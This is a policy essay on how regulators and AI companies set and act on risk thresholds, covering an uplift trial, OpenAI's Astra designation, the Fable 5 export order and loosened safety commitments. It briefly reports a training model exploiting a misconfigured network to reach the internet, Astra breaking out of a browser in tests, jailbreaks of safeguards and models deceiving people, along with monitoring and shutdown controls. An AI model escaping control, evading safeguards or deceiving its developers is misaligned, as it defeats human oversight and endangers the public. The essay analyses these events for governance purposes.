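The following invented example uses a network with three variables: whether a model can run convincing phishing campaigns, whether it passes a test, and whether phishing losses rise to a level that a regulator considers intolerable. Capable models pass the test 90 percent of the time, and other models pass 30 percent of the time. The chance of an intolerable rise is 40 percent if the model is capable and 5 percent if it is not. The table shows the probabilities after the model passes, for three starting beliefs.

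| Belief before the test that the model is capable | Belief after it passes | Chance of an intolerable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 20% | 43% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 31% |

The three regulators saw the same result and followed the same rules, yet their final estimates differ by a factor of three. They can use the network to trace the disagreement to their starting beliefs, and further tests would bring their estimates closer together. If they publish only the last column, the source of the disagreement is hidden.

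Some evidence on phishing could inform such a network. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, personalised emails persuaded 54 percent of recipients to click, about as many as emails by human experts and far more than the 12 percent for ordinary phishing. They also report about four times as many observed phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as five years earlier. The increase began before current AI tools existed, so an analyst would have to estimate how much of it AI caused. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat.

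One proposal is to use expert opinion where data are missing and to weight it as if it came from a dataset of a certain size. An overconfident expert can then outweigh real evidence. An estimate of a 20 percent chance with a weight of 50 counts as much as 10 successes in 50 real trials. If 50 real trials then produced 30 successes, the combined estimate would be 40 percent. With a weight of only 5, the expert's view would barely matter, and the estimate would be 56 percent.

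Jackson and colleagues argue that probability distributions prevent the false precision of single figures, but this is true only if the distributions are wide enough to reflect what nobody knows. A network can calculate a probability for an unprecedented disaster, but that doesn't make the result accurate. Jackson and colleagues concede that no objective data exist for validating a network about intolerable AI risks. They suggest partial checks, such as testing whether the network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. That check could work for phishing, which happens every day, but not for a catastrophe that has never occurred. They also accept that statistics cannot determine which risks are intolerable, because society has to make that choice.

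### A trial with 153 novices

Direct experiments can replace some of these assumptions, but they may not settle the question either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

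A random half of the participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The others had the internet but no language models. The core sequence was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a type of virus that laboratories commonly use as a research tool. With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) without AI.

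So few people finished that the direct comparison was very imprecise. Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five laboratory tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

| Estimate | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
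| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Each interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, which means a doubling. Even so, someone could select accurate findings to raise the alarm or to reassure people. The alarming ones are the 1.42 and the AI group's better performance on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The reassuring ones are that fewer people finished with AI than without it, that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and that participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

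The range of expected harm is just as wide. If 1,000 similar novices attempted the core sequence and 66 succeeded without AI, the pooled interval implies that between about 45 and 155 would succeed with it. Researchers would need around 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate.

The result may also be out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on the laboratory troubleshooting test rose from about 41 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 52 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models may therefore help novices more, but the trial shows that high test scores do not reliably lead to success in the laboratory. A regulator could reasonably keep inexpensive safeguards in place and fund a larger trial with current models. The 2025 result would not justify lifting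 the safeguards or halting development.

### Practical compromises

Regulators can act on such results in several ways without claiming to know more than they do. A rule based on whether AI doubles novices' chance of success illustrates how these approaches differ.

**Bands** replace one threshold with two. British regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI rule could restrict a model if the whole interval for uplift lay above 2, require nothing if it lay below 2, and require light safeguards and more testing if it included 2. The trial result would fall in the middle band, as would most small studies, and a company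 that prefers light safeguards to restriction would have little reason to pay for a larger study. The rule should therefore limit how long a model can stay in that band.

A *provisional number with an expiry date* shows that the number is a first attempt. But if the rule lapses on that date, companies gain by delaying its replacement, and if the old number stays in force, legislators can ignore the date. A better rule would name a fallback in advance, such as a temporary return to the middle band. For AI, a new generation of models may be a better reason for review than a fixed date.

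Regulators can also begin with qualitative wording and refine it later, which is sensible when no good test exists. But companies have not always moved towards precision. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks. The company later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. A promise to define "significant" later is worth little without a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it.

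Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a regulator treats a model as dangerous once it crosses a simple threshold, unless the developer shows otherwise, as the EU does with training compute. A regulator could presume that any model that beats human experts at laboratory troubleshooting gives novices serious help. Developers would then have a reason to run better trials. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which did not rule out a doubling, would not be enough. This is tolerable if the presumption leads only to extra monitoring, but if it led to a halt, it could amount to a ban, because few developers could recruit enough novices to overturn it.

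*Published uncertainty* means giving the interval, the source of each input and the assumptions that most affect the result. It comes closest to what Manski and Stirling recommend, and it makes the other devices easier to check. But each side can still quote the end of the interval that suits it, so, as with Anthropic's uplift trials, the rule has to specify beforehand how the interval determines the outcome.

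## What crossing a threshold sets off

A rule that settles in advance how to interpret an uncertain result has no effect unless someone acts on that interpretation. The lightest response is notification. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the EU code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The next step is investigation, in which an authority demands documents or further tests.

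Crossing a threshold may require a developer to add safeguards, such as closer monitoring of what its models do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The most severe response is to limit who may use a model or to stop the developer from training or releasing it.

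Lawmakers can attach any of these responses to a threshold in three ways.

| Link | What happens at the threshold | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The response follows at once | Fast, predictable and hard to lobby against | It follows a misleading indicator just as faithfully |
| Presumed unless rebutted | The response follows unless someone shows that it should not | Doubt no longer delays action | Rebuttal may be too slow or too expensive |
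| Discretionary | An official weighs the evidence and decides | The official can use evidence that nobody foresaw | Delay, political pressure and unequal treatment |

In its own research, OpenAI presumes that a serious security alarm is real. When its monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule for a training run, which staff can restart the same day. For a product with millions of users, a false alarm would be far more disruptive, and the developer would need a quick way to contest it, as providers can under the EU's compute presumption.

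### The 2009 pandemic phases

The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how an automatic link can go wrong. The World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale that measured only how far a new virus had spread. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 required a further outbreak in another region. WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6 on 11 June, although it judged the pandemic to be moderate in severity on the day it declared phase 6.

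Several governments, including Britain's, had already signed contracts that reserved vaccine and committed them to expensive purchases once phase 6 was declared. A virus no worse than a cold would trigger the purchases if it spread through two regions, but a deadly virus confined to one region would not. One of Britain's two contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate its way out when the pandemic proved mild.

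The link also led to pressure to change the threshold. In May 2009, Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before it moved to phase 6. They had a good point, but they asked for the change just as the virus was about to meet the existing criteria.

Critics accused WHO of rushing to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. In 2011, an independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing and concluded that WHO had, if anything, waited until the spread was undeniable. But the committee criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity and called the phases needlessly complex.

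WHO's 2013 guidance reduced its pandemic phases to four and separated them from national decisions, so that each country would act on its own assessment of the risk. In 2017 WHO added a method for judging severity, based on how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much strain it causes.

Legislators regulating AI could repeat the governments' mistake by borrowing a threshold that someone else wrote for another purpose. For example, OpenAI wrote its Critical level to decide on its own safeguards. If a state banned every model that OpenAI designates as Critical, the company would have a strong reason never to use the designation.

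### Astra: from doubt to designation

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest case so far of a company acting on its highest threshold. For both Critical cyber and Critical biology capability, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but its response to Astra was more selective.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported the pause that day. Work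 that met the requirements could continue, but on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had also stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, citing both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

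OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. By then it had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Because the model might have seen that test in training, OpenAI built another from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

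Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company still planned to release Astra soon because it judged the new safeguards sufficient. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by vetted defenders. Other users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber work and may interrupt legitimate tasks.

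When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Attempts are not independent in practice, and further layers of monitoring may catch requests the model fails to refuse, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

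Precaution helped by bringing in stricter controls 25 days before OpenAI was sure they were needed, but it also meant that the halt never clearly applied. On 7 August OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical, and when it did, it said that adequate safeguards were in place. The framework ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, so the company that wants to resume work also sets the condition for resuming it. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

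A later incident led to a broader stop than the threshold had. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. A safety review must precede each stage, but the advisory group's involvement is optional, since decisions "may be reviewed" with it.

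### Fable 5: eighteen days without a published threshold

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. The government used its discretion, and its order did not refer to any published threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
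| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models.

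Accounts of how long the controls lasted differ slightly. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal. The public waited at least one day longer. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal after about two and a half weeks as partial, but the 30 June letter that Cybersecurity News quotes removed the licence requirement for both models. The partial step was an earlier one for Mythos 5, and Reddie (2026) quotes its letter as saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners.

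The legal basis was also unclear. While the order was still secret, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) inferred that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used this power for chip exports to China. The letter became public on 16 June and was a notice of this kind. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a rule on military intelligence in a defined set of countries and a provision for temporary controls on emerging technology. The military intelligence rule fits poorly because the order covered foreigners from every country.

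Whether using a model counts as an export is also doubtful. A user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

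The reasons for the directive remain disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, and said the one it had reviewed revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

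Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

Outsiders still can't tell whether the order was a false alarm, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw and the government may have known something it could not publish. Discretion let the government act quickly, three days after the launch, on a weakness that no written threshold described. But Anthropic had no stated level to meet, and neither side has explained what technical changes allowed the models to return, so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

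Companies learned that the government might use the power again. Only ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had made early government access to new models voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's procedure. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

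### A court order and a high bar

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October it circulated a draft federal bill that describes such a process. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly examine the largest developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

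Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes when a federal agency could suspend a model under the proposal. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, but to define the risks that developers must assess and report rather than to limit what the government may stop.

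There are reasonable arguments for setting the bar high. A block is one of the most disruptive responses available, and a mistaken one can cut off every user, including hospitals, businesses and security teams. A judge would make the department show its evidence and would give the developer a chance to answer. An administration would also find it harder to punish a company it disliked. Some commentators suspected such a motive in June, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The bill requires only a risk of catastrophe, so the government would not have to wait for deaths before acting.

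TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks the limit for seeming to allow 49 deaths or $999 million in damage. Any fixed limit is open to that complaint. A more serious problem is that the limit concerns only the size of the harm. No federal agency could suspend a model with a 90 percent chance of causing $900 million in damage, an expected harm of $810 million. Yet a judge could block a model with a 10 percent chance of causing $2 billion in damage, an expected harm of only $200 million, if 10 percent counted as a foreseeable risk. The judge would have to decide what probability is enough, with no past cases to go by if the harm were unprecedented.

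The evidence would also often be weak. In the largest trial of AI help for novices in the laboratory, the result was compatible with both no effect and a doubling of their success. A department with a result like that would struggle to prove a near-term risk of mass casualties. The bill's list is also narrower than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lost sales for weeks because of an order it could not contest in advance, so it has an obvious interest in making future orders harder to issue.

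A better design would keep the high bar for a lasting block but let a judge order something milder on weaker evidence, such as limiting a model to vetted users while evaluators run more tests. In other disputes, American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. If that limit had applied to the Fable 5 order, the government would have had to justify it by 26 June.

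Anthropic's bill is one of several. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists bipartisan proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

### Emergency planning in China

China already has a general system for graded responses. Zhang and colleagues explain that its Emergency Response Law has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The national emergency plan now lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

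Severity levels of this kind help officials once something has gone wrong, but they give little warning of a harm that has never occurred. Zhang and colleagues therefore want China to require the developers of its most advanced models to adopt frontier safety policies, with capability thresholds and planned safeguards like those of Western companies. Writing the policy would belong to the first phase and regular testing to the second. Zhang and colleagues compare this to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

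In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary Chinese framework with two levels of thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" calls for stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents. The framework recommends testing models with sets of biology questions, so it shares the weakness of Western policies that rely on such question sets.

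The proposal partly fits Chinese practice. Providers of public AI services must already register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so regulators could add tests for catastrophic risks to an existing procedure. But current rules mainly cover content and ordinary security, and companies' commitments on severe risks are voluntary. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the results. A mandate that let each company choose its thresholds and keep its results private would add little.

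### Why companies loosen commitments

Promising years ahead to pause at a threshold has a low expected cost, because the company may never reach it. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance of reaching a threshold within three years, and a pause would then cost it $5 billion. The expected cost when it signs the commitment is $500 million. If it reaches the threshold, the cost is the full $5 billion, and the people who must pay it can also rewrite the commitment. Karnofsky's argument that sceptics and believers can sign the same commitment depends on this low initial cost, which also makes commitments fragile.

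Anthropic's February 2026 policy change followed this pattern. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training of more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

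This argument has force, since a pause by one company does little good if rivals soon build the same model. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic's promise to pause won it trust. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a training run and held back new models, so a company can slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

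OpenAI has a similar exception. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When two companies each have such an exception, the first to relax its rules gives the other a reason to relax its own.

Companies also revise their rules because they learn more. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its rewrite as models approached or reached thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The company says it needs a broader approach because the existing framework covers too little of what can go wrong in training. The September escape supports that view. Until OpenAI publishes the new text, it will be unclear whether the new rules are stricter at the Critical level.

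### The retroactive argument

Some advocates of a pause respond to shifting thresholds by proposing retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what conditions for a pause a careful person would have written in 2020. One likely condition would have been an AI system that deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Since systems have now done such things, or come close, the advocates want companies to act as if they had made that commitment in 2020 and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and put them in place.

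People get used to each new capability, so a result that would have alarmed them in 2020 may now seem ordinary. Asking what they would have said earlier is a useful check on this.

The usual reply is that early thresholds were poorly defined. For example, many models already met the literal wording of Anthropic's old upper biological threshold before the company revised it. A commitment to pause at the first sign of deception would have had the same fault if a single contrived test could trigger it. The imagined commitments of 2020 were also never made, and someone inventing them today can choose conditions they know models have since met.

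However, drawing a threshold badly is a weaker excuse for abandoning it than it seems. The absence of a disaster after a crossing does not prove that the threshold was too low, just as nine safe flights did not prove the space shuttle safe. A company that abandons a threshold should therefore explain what it has learned about the danger, not only that its models have crossed the threshold. The demand for a pause until researchers agree is also flawed, because they disagree so much that the pause might never end.

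A more workable version would use commitments that companies have published. Each time a developer revised a threshold, it would have to assess its current models against both the old and the new text. If the old text required a halt and the new text did not, the developer would have to publish that fact and its reasons, so that readers could tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from its commitment.

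### Who may change a threshold

Thresholds do need revision, so a good rule limits who can change them and when changes take effect. The simplest protection would be to apply a new threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, and to keep the old one for any model already under assessment. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but not to release a model that had just crossed it. An exception for urgent corrections would need the consent of someone outside the company.

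**Outside judges** can supply that consent. Courts are independent but know little about AI, while evaluators know more but may depend on the developer for income. Anthropic's bill would combine the two and let developers pay evaluators only if this doesn't affect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI had no such check on its Astra decision. It planned to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but kept the threshold decision for itself.

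Publishing reasons would have helped most in the Fable 5 case. The Commerce Department could have stated the capability that worried it, the kind of evidence it had and what Anthropic had to fix without revealing the details of the jailbreak. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all. Issuing a short public statement with each letter would address part of that objection without slowing an emergency order.

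Expiry dates work better for restrictions than for safeguards. When an emergency block expires, the government has to return with better evidence to renew it. A duty to protect a dangerous model should continue until someone shows that it is no longer needed, because the danger remains even if the duty lapses.

Exercises can show before a crisis whether a response is possible. If officials had rehearsed an order against foreign users, they might have discovered that Anthropic couldn't separate those users from Americans. OpenAI now has teams of models continuously attack its isolated research systems to see whether the models can reach the internet. A regulator could go further and time the response from the first alarm until the last copy of a model stops. An exercise would also show who hesitates and whether anyone involved has the authority to overrule a company's leadership.
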